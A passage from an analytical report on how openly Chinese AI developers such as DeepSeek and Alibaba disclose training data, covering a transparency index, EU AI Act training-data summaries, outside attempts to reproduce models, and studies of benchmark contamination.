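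Both companies earned points for explaining how they made synthetic data and for stating the size of their training data. Four of DeepSeek's other eight points on building the model came from its unusually detailed account of its hardware. Training R1 and R1-Zero took 512 H800 chips about 278 hours, and making the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $294,000, matching the cost DeepSeek reported for R1. DeepSeek did not earn the point for computation because it published chip-hours rather than the count of operations the indicator requires.

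The scorers sometimes gave more credit to a general statement than to a technical one, so a gap of a few points between two companies doesn't mean much. DeepSeek earned two points on data processing for stating on a web page that it filters out spam, violence and pornography. Alibaba earned none, although its Qwen3 report explains that it labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety. Alibaba then chose its data mixture document by document, after experiments on small models. The scorers decided that it hadn't described the specific methods or their purposes.

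Alibaba's labels are more revealing than its score. Alibaba has labelled 30 trillion tokens by subject, so it could add up the labels and publish a table of each subject's share with very little work. The effort of measuring the corpus can't be why it hasn't published one.

None of the 13 companies disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the benchmarks it reported scores on. A reader comparing Qwen3's scores with those of Claude or Gemini couldn't tell how much such overlap had inflated any of them.

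### How much the scores depend on who filled in the forms

Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit reports, and seven agreed. Z.ai did not respond. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and four others, the index team compiled the reports itself from websites, code repositories and papers. A Chinese-speaking team member covered the Chinese documents, and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude searched for information the team had missed. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4 percent of the time.

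The arrangement probably lowered the Chinese companies' scores somewhat. The six companies whose reports the index team compiled averaged 25, while the seven that wrote their own averaged 54. This gap overstates the effect, because companies with more to disclose are probably more willing to take part. The team also sent every company its provisional scores, and the replies raised scores by almost ten points on average. Anthropic scored 46 even though the team compiled its report.

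The index's website lists no edition after December 2025, so DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 have no scores. DeepSeek and Alibaba would probably score lower with their newest models. DeepSeek earned three of its points by disclosing the duration, hardware and division of computing time for V3 and R1, but it has published none of these for V4. Alibaba might keep only one of its six points for building the model if it were judged on the sparse model card for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B alone. That point is for naming its own cloud as the provider of computing power.

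### What the EU AI Act requires

The index can pressure developers only through embarrassment, whereas Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights.

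Providers must use a form that the Commission published in July 2025. It is six pages long and has three parts, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* requires a provider to give:

- the approximate size of the training data. For text, the provider can simply tick one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion.
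- the names of large public datasets.
- whether it has licences from rights holders, and for which types of content.
- the names of its web crawlers, when they collected data, and the top 10 percent of the internet domains they covered, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list fewer domains.
- whether it used data from its own users, and from which services.
- whether it used synthetic data, and which models produced it.
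- what it did to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

The Commission's form requires less detail on size than Chinese developers already publish. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, V4's 33 trillion and Qwen3's 36 trillion fall in the same top range. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the Commission for accepting such broad ranges instead of precise figures on size, composition and origin. The form doesn't require the share of each source, the number of repetitions or the filtering rules, so even a perfect summary would not give outsiders the data mixture.

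The other entries would let site owners look for their domain in the list and learn which crawler to block. They would also show whether a developer had trained on the output of a rival's model, a question DeepSeek has faced since R1. A developer that buys data can still keep its sellers' names private, because it only has to say whether it has licences from rights holders.

The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began, such as R1 and Qwen3. Summaries for newer models, such as V4, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, are due by the time the models enter the European market.

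The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds 500 million euros, so it would set the maximum for Alibaba but perhaps not for a small start-up. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model. That would hurt a company that sells access to its model, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

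The Act can apply to developers based outside Europe, because the Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. A developer can avoid the Act's duties by clearly excluding the EU, as Tencent did in its 2024 licence for Hunyuan-Large. The duties then pass to any company that builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe.

### Why open-source models still need a summary

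The Act excuses providers of open-source models from two other duties: preparing technical documentation for the authorities and giving separate documentation to companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must also let anyone use, change and share the model.

The exemption doesn't extend to the public summary because, as the Act's recitals explain, an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. European lawmakers therefore drew the same distinction between model and data that runs through the Chinese releases. Publishing the weights and architecture makes some paperwork unnecessary because people can examine the model themselves, but they still can't examine the data.

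DeepSeek's MIT licence meets the exemption's licensing condition, but Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't. It requires large companies that sell access to the model to get a separate agreement, and the Commission's guidelines rule out licences with such terms. Models with systemic risk lose the exemption whatever their licence. This probably affects DeepSeek's V4-Pro, since its training seems to have passed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

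A provider without the exemption must document where its data came from and how it selected the data, and must give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, on request. The public has no right to see it. Both European and Chinese officials can obtain information about a corpus that its developer withholds from the public.

### How the AI Accountability Lab grades summaries

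Providers fill in the Commission's form themselves, and they can do so in ways that reveal very little. Blankvoort and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI Accountability Lab, designed a method for telling a good summary from a poor one. It consists of 242 questions, such as whether the provider names its crawlers and whether the links work. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* gives each question a weight from 1 to 25, according to how much harm a missing answer would do. The score is then

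100 × (weighted points earned ÷ maximum weighted points).

The lab scores each summary separately for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find the summary, understand it and act on it). An A+ requires at least 95 percent, an A 90, a B+ 80, a B 75, a C+ 60, a C 50, a D+ 40 and a D 25. The lab's wording is harsher than the letters suggest, because it describes documents with a C as "not transparent and useful".

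The grades have two weaknesses as a measure of openness about data. First, the lab generally assumes that the answers are true unless the summary contradicts itself, and it would struggle to check them without the corpus. Second, Blankvoort and colleagues report that 84 of the 242 questions are about the document as a whole or general information such as the provider's name. A company could therefore improve its grade by completing the form more carefully, without revealing anything new about its sources.

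AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries in August, just after enforcement began. The lab had found only five by January. Most got a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl but not which of its dated editions they had used, so nobody could look up which pages were in the corpus. No provider had named the sites it crawled, although the form requires a list of crawled domains. Some summaries were very hard to find. For example, OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the Act, away from its models' documentation.

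### The Chinese summaries

In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. By early December it had found 80 summaries in all, and AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had graded 64 of them. Four Chinese companies were now on the list, and their grades covered much the same range as those of large American companies:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
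|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| **MiniMax M3** | MiniMax | C+ | C |
| **Hy3** | Tencent | C+ | C |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
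| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| **Seed 2.0 Pro** | ByteDance | C | D+ |
| **DeepSeek-V4** | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

MiniMax has published its summary on the official form since July. MiniMax (2026) names the provider as Nanonoble Pte. Ltd., apparently a Singapore company, and lists Prighter GmbH as its authorised representative. A European publisher that suspects MiniMax copied its work can therefore contact a named company. MiniMax also states that M3 does not depend on any other model, meaning it is not a fine-tuned version of one.

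According to the summary, M3 entered the European market on 1 June 2026, but version 1.0 of the summary is dated 22 July. If no earlier version existed, MiniMax published it seven weeks late, but eleven days before enforcement began. MiniMax says in its *Terms & Policy* that it publishes the document to support customers who want to use its models in the EU, so European customers may have influenced the company as much as the threat of a fine did.

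An August version of AI Accountability Lab's *Minimax M3* scored the usefulness of each section of MiniMax's summary, giving 100 percent to the section on synthetic and other data, about 40 percent to the one on crawled data, and zero to the one on user data. The summary was therefore least useful to website owners and users of MiniMax's services, who are most likely to want to act on it. Its overall score for usefulness was 48.9 percent, a D+. The lab has since raised the grade to a C, which may have required little more than one extra percentage point.

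ByteDance has summaries for several models. Its video and image generators, Seedance and Seedream, did no better than Seed 2.0 Pro.

DeepSeek-V4's transparency grade is the lowest of any Chinese model on the list. Of the 64 entries, only Midjourney's models and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lower. But DeepSeek has the same D+ for usefulness as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all four give rights holders little to act on.

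DeepSeek scored 11 of the index's 34 points for building the model and OpenAI scored at most three, but the lab gave OpenAI the better transparency grade. The index team drew on anything a company had published, so DeepSeek benefited from its technical reports. The lab mainly grades one form, which OpenAI filled in more fully. An engineer would learn more from DeepSeek's publications. A copyright lawyer would find OpenAI's summary slightly clearer, though neither company discloses much about which works it used.

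### Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai

The lab's December page does not include Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. They are not among the providers whose summaries it has graded or is still evaluating, and none of their models is on its list of 46 that need a summary and don't seem to have one.

Their absence from that last list doesn't mean they have complied. The list is preliminary and contains no Chinese models, even though the lab noted in August that Moonshot and Alibaba had recently released powerful ones. Most likely, the lab hasn't yet assessed what these companies are required to publish. They could also have published summaries where the lab didn't look, since it had so much trouble finding the American ones.

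Legally, the three companies are in much the same position as DeepSeek. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and GLM-5.3 all came out after August 2025, so the extension to 2027 doesn't apply to them. Unless a company has kept its model off the European market, it should already have a public summary, even if the model has an open licence. The lab reports that the AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied.

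Summaries are also missing for American models. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI account for 24 of the 46 models on the lab's list of missing summaries, and European officials would miss all 46 if they pursued only Chinese companies. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab has found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight release.

### Does opening the weights lead to openness about data?

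The index gives some support to the idea that open developers are more transparent in general. On average, the five companies with open weights outscored the eight closed ones in all three groups of indicators. But the open companies' total scores varied widely. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all finished in the bottom half. Writer, an American company that keeps its model's weights closed, came second with 72.

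The lab gave Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and its closed Gemini 3 Pro identical grades. This may be partly because Google has used one summary for a whole family of models, a practice the lab criticised in August. Even so, releasing Gemma's weights did not lead Google to publish a better account of its data.

Nationality explains little of the difference either. Wan and colleagues put the American average at 36.5 without IBM, against 29 for the two Chinese companies, but two companies are too few to say much about a country. The American companies' lead comes mainly from the indicators on use and policies after release. The Chinese companies are ahead of most American ones on weights and architecture. DeepSeek and Alibaba resemble Meta on data, since Meta is also open about its weights and also scored only a third of the points for acquiring data.

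The developers at the top of the lab's list are mostly small or publicly supported. Pleias, a French start-up, trains on text that anyone may reuse, and the Swiss AI Initiative publishes Apertus with its data and code. They can name their datasets easily because they have nothing to hide from competitors or rights holders. Larger models can be this open too. The largest Apertus model from 2025 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the six-operations formula, this took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds as many as V4-Pro's training.

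Among companies, the type of customer seems to matter more than the country. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers want to know what went into a model because they take on its risks when they build it into their own products. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored only 39, so customer type can't be the whole explanation.

A company also gives up less by being open about a small model. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million, of which $4 million went to data processing, twice as much as the final pre-training run. A company with a much larger model and close rivals would probably give away far more by describing its data.

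## Can anyone rebuild one of these models from what is published?

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot don't publish enough for anyone else to recreate one of their large models. Outsiders have had more success rebuilding parts of the training process and building different models that score about as well. People use the word "reproduction" for all three of these aims.

In the strictest sense, rebuilding a model means reproducing its weights exactly. In a looser sense, it means producing a statistically equivalent model, which differs from the original no more than a second run by the same developer with a different random seed would. In the loosest sense, it means producing a model, by any method, that gets similar scores on the same tests.

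| What it takes | Identical weights | Equivalent model | Similar scores | Published for V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | the same | the same | any that works | yes |
| Training code and settings | the same | the same, or code that does the same job | any that work | most settings, no training code |
| Corpus and mixture | the same | the same, or a close rebuild | any good enough | broad categories |
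| Order of the data | the same | the same broad stages | any | almost nothing |
| Random seed | the same | any | any | no |
| Order of arithmetic | the same | any | any | some of the routines |
| Post-training tasks and rewards | the same | the same, or a close rebuild | any good enough | methods only |

### Identical weights

Even with the same code, data and seed, two training runs rarely produce exactly the same weights. Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units and may not combine the parts in the same order each time. Each small difference carries over into the next update of the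 weights.

*Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that language models trained with one-bit weights differed between runs even with the same seed and settings. Their average error differed by up to about 0.02, or about 2 percent in the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token.

DeepSeek has dealt with this problem internally. *DeepSeek-V4* describes routines that always add numbers in the same order. For instance, when many processor units contribute to one sum, each writes to its own buffer, and the program then adds the buffers in a fixed sequence. Engineers can therefore repeat a stretch of training bit for bit, which helps them find out why the error suddenly jumps.

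Outsiders cannot use these routines to repeat V4's training because they don't have the 33 trillion tokens, their exact order or the random seed. They might also need the same kind of chip, since a routine that always gives the same result on one chip can give a slightly different result on another.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed this last obstacle for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Its mathematical routines add numbers in the same order on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors, which makes the calculations slower. They also set extremely small numbers to zero everywhere, because Apple's chips do so anyway, and calculate each random number from the seed and its position. The order of the data doesn't depend on the number of machines, so it stays the same even if some fail partway through.

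The team released the corpus, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and anyone can rerun a single step on a home computer and compare the result. It is therefore possible to reproduce a model's exact weights, but only if the developer plans for this from the start and publishes everything.

### Open-R1

The best-known attempts at a rebuild are of R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 without its training code or most of its data. About a week later, Hugging Face began a project to replicate the training pipeline and the synthetic data, which its *Open-R1* calls the missing pieces.

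The project page for Hugging Face's *Open R1* sets out three steps: rebuild the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, repeat the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and train a base model into something like R1. The page marks only the first step as complete, in May 2025.

For that step, Hugging Face collected 350,000 verified solutions that R1 had written to problems in mathematics, coding and science. It then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. DeepSeek had made its own 7-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen base. The scores are percentages:

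| Test | Hugging Face's rebuild | DeepSeek's model, measured by Hugging Face | DeepSeek's model, as DeepSeek reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.7 | 51.3 | 55.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 89.0 | 93.5 | 92.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 | 37.6 |

The rebuild is close to the original on three of the four tests and clearly behind on MATH-500. On AIME, it scores higher than Hugging Face measured for DeepSeek's model but lower than DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek said it sampled between 4 and 64 answers per question, but not how many for each test. AIME has only 30 questions, so scores can vary considerably between runs. Even with the weights, Hugging Face couldn't exactly reproduce the AIME score of DeepSeek's largest distilled model. It measured 63.0, while DeepSeek had reported 70.0.

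The rebuild also depended on R1, which generated all the solutions. It shows that someone who already has R1 can make small models much like DeepSeek's, but it gives little information about how to make R1. The rebuild also relied on a Qwen base model, whose training corpus Alibaba has never published.

*OpenThoughts* describes a similar success with a larger model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its public dataset of about a million examples matched DeepSeek's distilled model of that size on standard reasoning tests. To improve the dataset further, its developers ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to choose and generate examples. Many of these might have been unnecessary if DeepSeek had published its data and its own experiments.

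### DAPO

Reinforcement learning is harder to rebuild because the model has no finished solutions to copy. DeepSeek reported that its method raised Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model, to 47 percent on AIME 2024. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, applied DeepSeek's published method to the same base model, but the first run reached only 30 percent.

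The method was Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek later used for V4's specialists too. It compares the reward rᵢ of answer *i* with the rewards of the other answers in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The DAPO team found several weaknesses in this procedure and fixed them one after another:

| Change, added to all the earlier ones | AIME 2024 (%) |
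|---|---|
| Published method alone | 30 |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit, instead of punishing them | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, instead of every answer | 42 |
| Skip problems that the model always or never solves | 50 |

The third row covers the method's safety limit on how much an update changes a token's probability. At the usual setting, there is little incentive to raise the probability by more than 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, so the model rarely learns to choose unlikely tokens. In the team's early runs, the model's answers to some problems soon became almost identical. Raising the upper limit to 28 percent kept them more varied.

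The last change was to replace problems that the model could not learn from. The team sampled 16 answers per problem and gave each a reward of 1 or −1. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the formula produces no training signal. This happens with more problems as the model improves. Replacing them gave the largest gain in the table, although the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the team added the changes.

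With all the changes, the model passed DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. The team published its code and 17,000 mathematics problems, so others can repeat the work.

The team suspects that the R1 paper left out critical details, which is plausible because other groups had also struggled to match DeepSeek's results. But the team also lacked the problems DeepSeek trained on, which could explain some of the gap. The peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, published six months later, didn't settle the question, so nobody outside the company can tell whether DeepSeek used the same fixes as the team, different ones, or better training problems.

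DAPO is still good evidence for DeepSeek's main claim about R1-Zero, that a base model can learn to reason at length from rewards alone. Its model went from almost 0 to 50 percent on AIME without training on anyone's worked solutions during reinforcement learning. In one respect this is better evidence than an exact rerun, because it shows that the effect doesn't depend on DeepSeek's set of problems.

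### Puro-2B

Both of these projects started from base models that Alibaba had already pre-trained. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) started from random weights, aiming to match Qwen2-1.5B, a small Alibaba model from 2024, for less than $5,090 using RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards. They took the architecture almost unchanged from a newer Qwen model and assembled their own corpus from public datasets of web text, code and mathematics.

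Their model averaged 55.5 percent across 15 tests after training on 919 billion tokens, which cost $4,370 in computing. Qwen2-1.5B averaged 55.1 percent. A longer run on 1.4 trillion tokens cost $6,890 and reached 57.8 percent, still below the 60.7 percent of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Alibaba's next model of that size.

The models have similar averages but differ widely on individual tests. The cheaper Puro model scores 20.7 percent on the programming test HumanEval, where Qwen2-1.5B scores 27.4. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Puro leads by 41.1 to 31.7. Luo and colleagues matched the average, but someone studying Qwen2-1.5B's behavior or mistakes couldn't use Puro in its place.

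The price is also incomplete, much like DeepSeek's figure for V3. It covers only chip time in the final run and leaves out data preparation, trial runs to choose the data, failed runs and salaries. The team calculated the hourly rate by spreading the cost of its own cards over five years, and an investment firm provided computing power. RTX 5090s are hard to rent, and the same amount of peak computation would cost about 2.7 times as much on rented H200s, a common data-centre chip.

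### Which results carry over

Puro-2B also tested one of DeepSeek's methods. To save time, DeepSeek-V3 did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, giving each small block its own scale so that a few extreme values wouldn't make the rest less accurate. Luo and colleagues trained models of five sizes with and without this method. It raised the error by less than 0.004 at every size and made training 36 percent faster for the model closest in size to Puro-2B. The method therefore also worked for another team using different chips and data.

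AMD similarly tested an idea from Alibaba, a gate that adjusts the output of attention. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a model trained with and without the gate on 200 billion tokens each. The average score was 50.33 with the gate and 49.86 without it. The gain is small, and one pair of runs can't show how much of it is luck, but it is in the same direction as Alibaba's results.

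Outsiders can confirm methods like these because a method should work on more than one corpus. But a model's scores depend on the corpus it was trained on, so nobody else can reproduce V4's scores without DeepSeek's data.

### What a repeatable release contains

AMD released Instella-MoE with a checkpoint from each of six training stages, from pre-training to the last round of reinforcement learning, along with the settings, data mixtures, training code and test procedures. The model has 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 7.1 trillion tokens. Its design borrows heavily from DeepSeek, including the compressed attention and the tokenizer. Liu and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max among recent open-weight models, most of which can't be rebuilt this way.

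Someone who follows AMD's recipe should get a statistically equivalent model. The weights would differ, but AMD treats such differences as harmless and even useful. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that running the second stage of pre-training three times with different seeds and merging the weights improved the earlier Instella-3B. Equivalence is harder to prove for a large model, because doing so requires knowing how much scores vary between seeds, and few developers can afford to train a large model twice.

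The Japanese project LLM-jp-4 shows how a release can be repeatable even when some of the data can't be redistributed. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) trained two models on about 12 trillion tokens each, using only data, software and outside models that other people can obtain or can replace with an equivalent by following public information. Each dataset has a release level. At the most open level, the project may redistribute the data. At the next two, it may train public models on the data but not share copies, so outsiders have to collect the data from its source or build something similar.

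The project applied this rule strictly. A Llama model had helped select the pages in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of educational web pages, and Meta's licence might have imposed conditions on anything trained on that collection. The team therefore repeated the selection with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has a permissive licence. Qwen3 graded 450,000 pages, and a small classifier trained on these grades then scored all 24.5 billion documents in the larger FineWeb collection. A Chinese open-weight model thus helped to make a more open model, although nobody outside Alibaba knows what training data influenced Qwen3's grades.

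A release can also include the code and leave out the data. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes LightningLM, a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, whose developers published the weights and the complete training code. Users must supply their own corpus, so they can repeat the whole procedure but will end up with a different model.

### Would the data help if nobody can afford the run?

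Even with the full corpus, hardly anyone could afford to train V4-Pro again. Pre-training took roughly 10²⁵ operations, by the earlier estimate. A single run would cost about $30 million, assuming the speed DeepSeek got from its chips for V3 and the $4 an hour that Luo and colleagues list for an H200. That is about 7,000 times the price of the cheaper Puro run. Much smaller models are also expensive. Luo and colleagues put one repeat of SmolLM3, a fully open model with 3 billion parameters, at $719,000.

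The objection is sound for universities and most companies, but weaker for large companies and governments. LLM-jp-4's smaller model, with 8.6 billion parameters, took about a sixteenth as much computation as V4-Pro by the same formula.

Most questions about a corpus can be answered without repeating the full training run. AMD's 200-billion-token experiments each took about one three-thousandth of V4-Pro's computation, which would cost about $11,000 at the same speed and price. With DeepSeek's corpus, a university could train small models on samples with and without a particular source, and measure what the source contributes.

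Luo and colleagues tested how the order of training data affects a model. Starting from one checkpoint, they trained on the same 960 billion tokens twice, at about $5,000 per run. In one run they shuffled the data, and in the other they put the better-rated text from each source last. The shuffled run averaged 56.0 percent and the ordered one 57.2. They warn that test questions in the later data could explain part of the gain. But a refined version of the ordered run still led after both models received the same fine-tuning, scoring 68.7 percent against 66.9 on school mathematics problems. No outsider can run an equivalent test on the agent data that DeepSeek added midway through V4's training.

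A small rerun of V4's recipe would provide evidence about V4, but not proof, because small experiments can mislead. Luo and colleagues note that small, briefly trained models may be too weak to give stable results after post-training. Alibaba had a similar experience with Flash-Next, when one change looked harmless in pre-training but caused problems later.

Searching a corpus for a particular text avoids this problem because it involves no training. It is also cheap by comparison. LLM-jp's classifier, which evaluated every document rather than just looking for matching words, processed 24.5 billion documents in about a day and a half on 128 chips. That would cost about $18,000 at $4 per chip-hour.

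## What can outsiders learn about the training data from the weights?

Outsiders can't search the training data for Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's V4, but they can examine the weights, where training leaves traces. Researchers have used these traces to look for memorised exam questions and books, to estimate what kinds of text a developer used, and to test whether one company's model is derived from another's. They can show convincingly that a model has memorised a text, but can almost never rule out that a text was in the training data.

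### Completing the exam question

A test score means little if the model saw the questions in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for this kind of contamination in Alibaba's Qwen by cutting mathematics problems short. They gave each model the first 60 percent of a problem, had it continue with the most probable token at every step, and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word. The results are percentages:

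| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B (base) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 43.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 48.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It correctly completed the question, which was about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Llama generated a different question, about divisors.

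Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024 and Qwen3 in April 2025, so neither model could have trained on problems that came out in May 2025. Skill at mathematics doesn't help a model predict how someone worded a problem. The drop from 54.6 percent to zero is therefore strong evidence that many MATH-500 problems were in the training data.

The test is less reliable when the model gets more of the problem, because the last few words are often easy to guess. Given the first 80 percent, Llama completed 17.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the thirty AIME 2025 problems, which didn't exist when Alibaba released the model.

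Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the right answer when given only 60 percent of a problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 53.6 percent of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Llama correctly answered only 1.6 percent of the complete problems in the same setup. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama correctly answered 15 percent of the shortened problems.

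None of this shows that Alibaba trained on the tests deliberately. Wu and colleagues point out that GitHub repositories contain many of these problems with their solutions, and that removing every copy from a web crawl is very hard. Alibaba said in its 2024 reports that it filtered out training text that overlapped heavily with test questions, but such a filter can miss copies with different formatting or wording. The company does not appear to have officially responded to the study.

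### Random rewards

The study was partly a response to a strange result about reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The same training often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

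With random rewards, the corrections should cancel out on average. Wu and colleagues argue that the training instead helped Qwen retrieve answers it had already memorised. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. This supports their explanation, but the arithmetic problems are a different type from those in MATH-500 as well as newer, so memorisation may not be the only reason the results differ.

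Shao and colleagues prefer another explanation, based on the usual 20 percent limit on raising a token's probability, which the DAPO team had relaxed. A token with a probability of 0.85 would hit this limit at 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the limit affects only less likely tokens. Training can then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen tends to reason by writing code without running it, and random rewards raised the share of answers that did this from 65 percent to over 90 percent.

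In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that this effect is too small to teach the model anything. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, which suggests that such gains aren't confined to models with contaminated data.

Better evidence on this point comes from OLMo 2, whose training data is public. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards and tested it on synthetic school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 13.5 percent to about 27 percent on average over 16 runs, and to 57 percent in the best run. A checkpoint from slightly earlier in training hardly improved, even when trained on the same answers and rewards. Random rewards can therefore bring out abilities that a model has but rarely uses, even when no test questions have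 leaked into its training data.

Much of the apparent learning from random rewards may simply have been recovery from a bad prompt format. Wu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 50.6 percent on MATH-500 when the question comes in Alibaba's standard chat format, and 72.2 percent without it. The 21.6-point difference nearly matches the gain from random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the same model's score by 19.4 percent without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that studies of this kind understated the models' starting scores.

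*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of memorization inside Qwen. After training with spurious rewards, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to Qwen, while the text of the problems became less predictable. For Llama, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues traced the recall to layers 18 to 20 of Qwen, and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting particular neurons there. They found no such pattern for LiveMathBench, where the small gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were right, wrong or random, and probably resulted from better formatting.

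Two of Yan's co-authors work at Alibaba, and one of Chen's co-authors works at DAMO, its research arm, so the company's researchers have published on both sides. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the question as open. The random-reward result is poor evidence of contamination by itself, since many other things could cause it. The completion test is much better evidence, and none of the rival explanations accounts for it.

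### The models of 2026

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer Chinese base models for leaked test questions without giving them any part of those questions. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out the next questions in the test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, including any answer options and the official answer.

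| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tencent Hy3-preview | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (advanced science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500, leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
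| Average score on 20 tests | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with no credit for leaked questions | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

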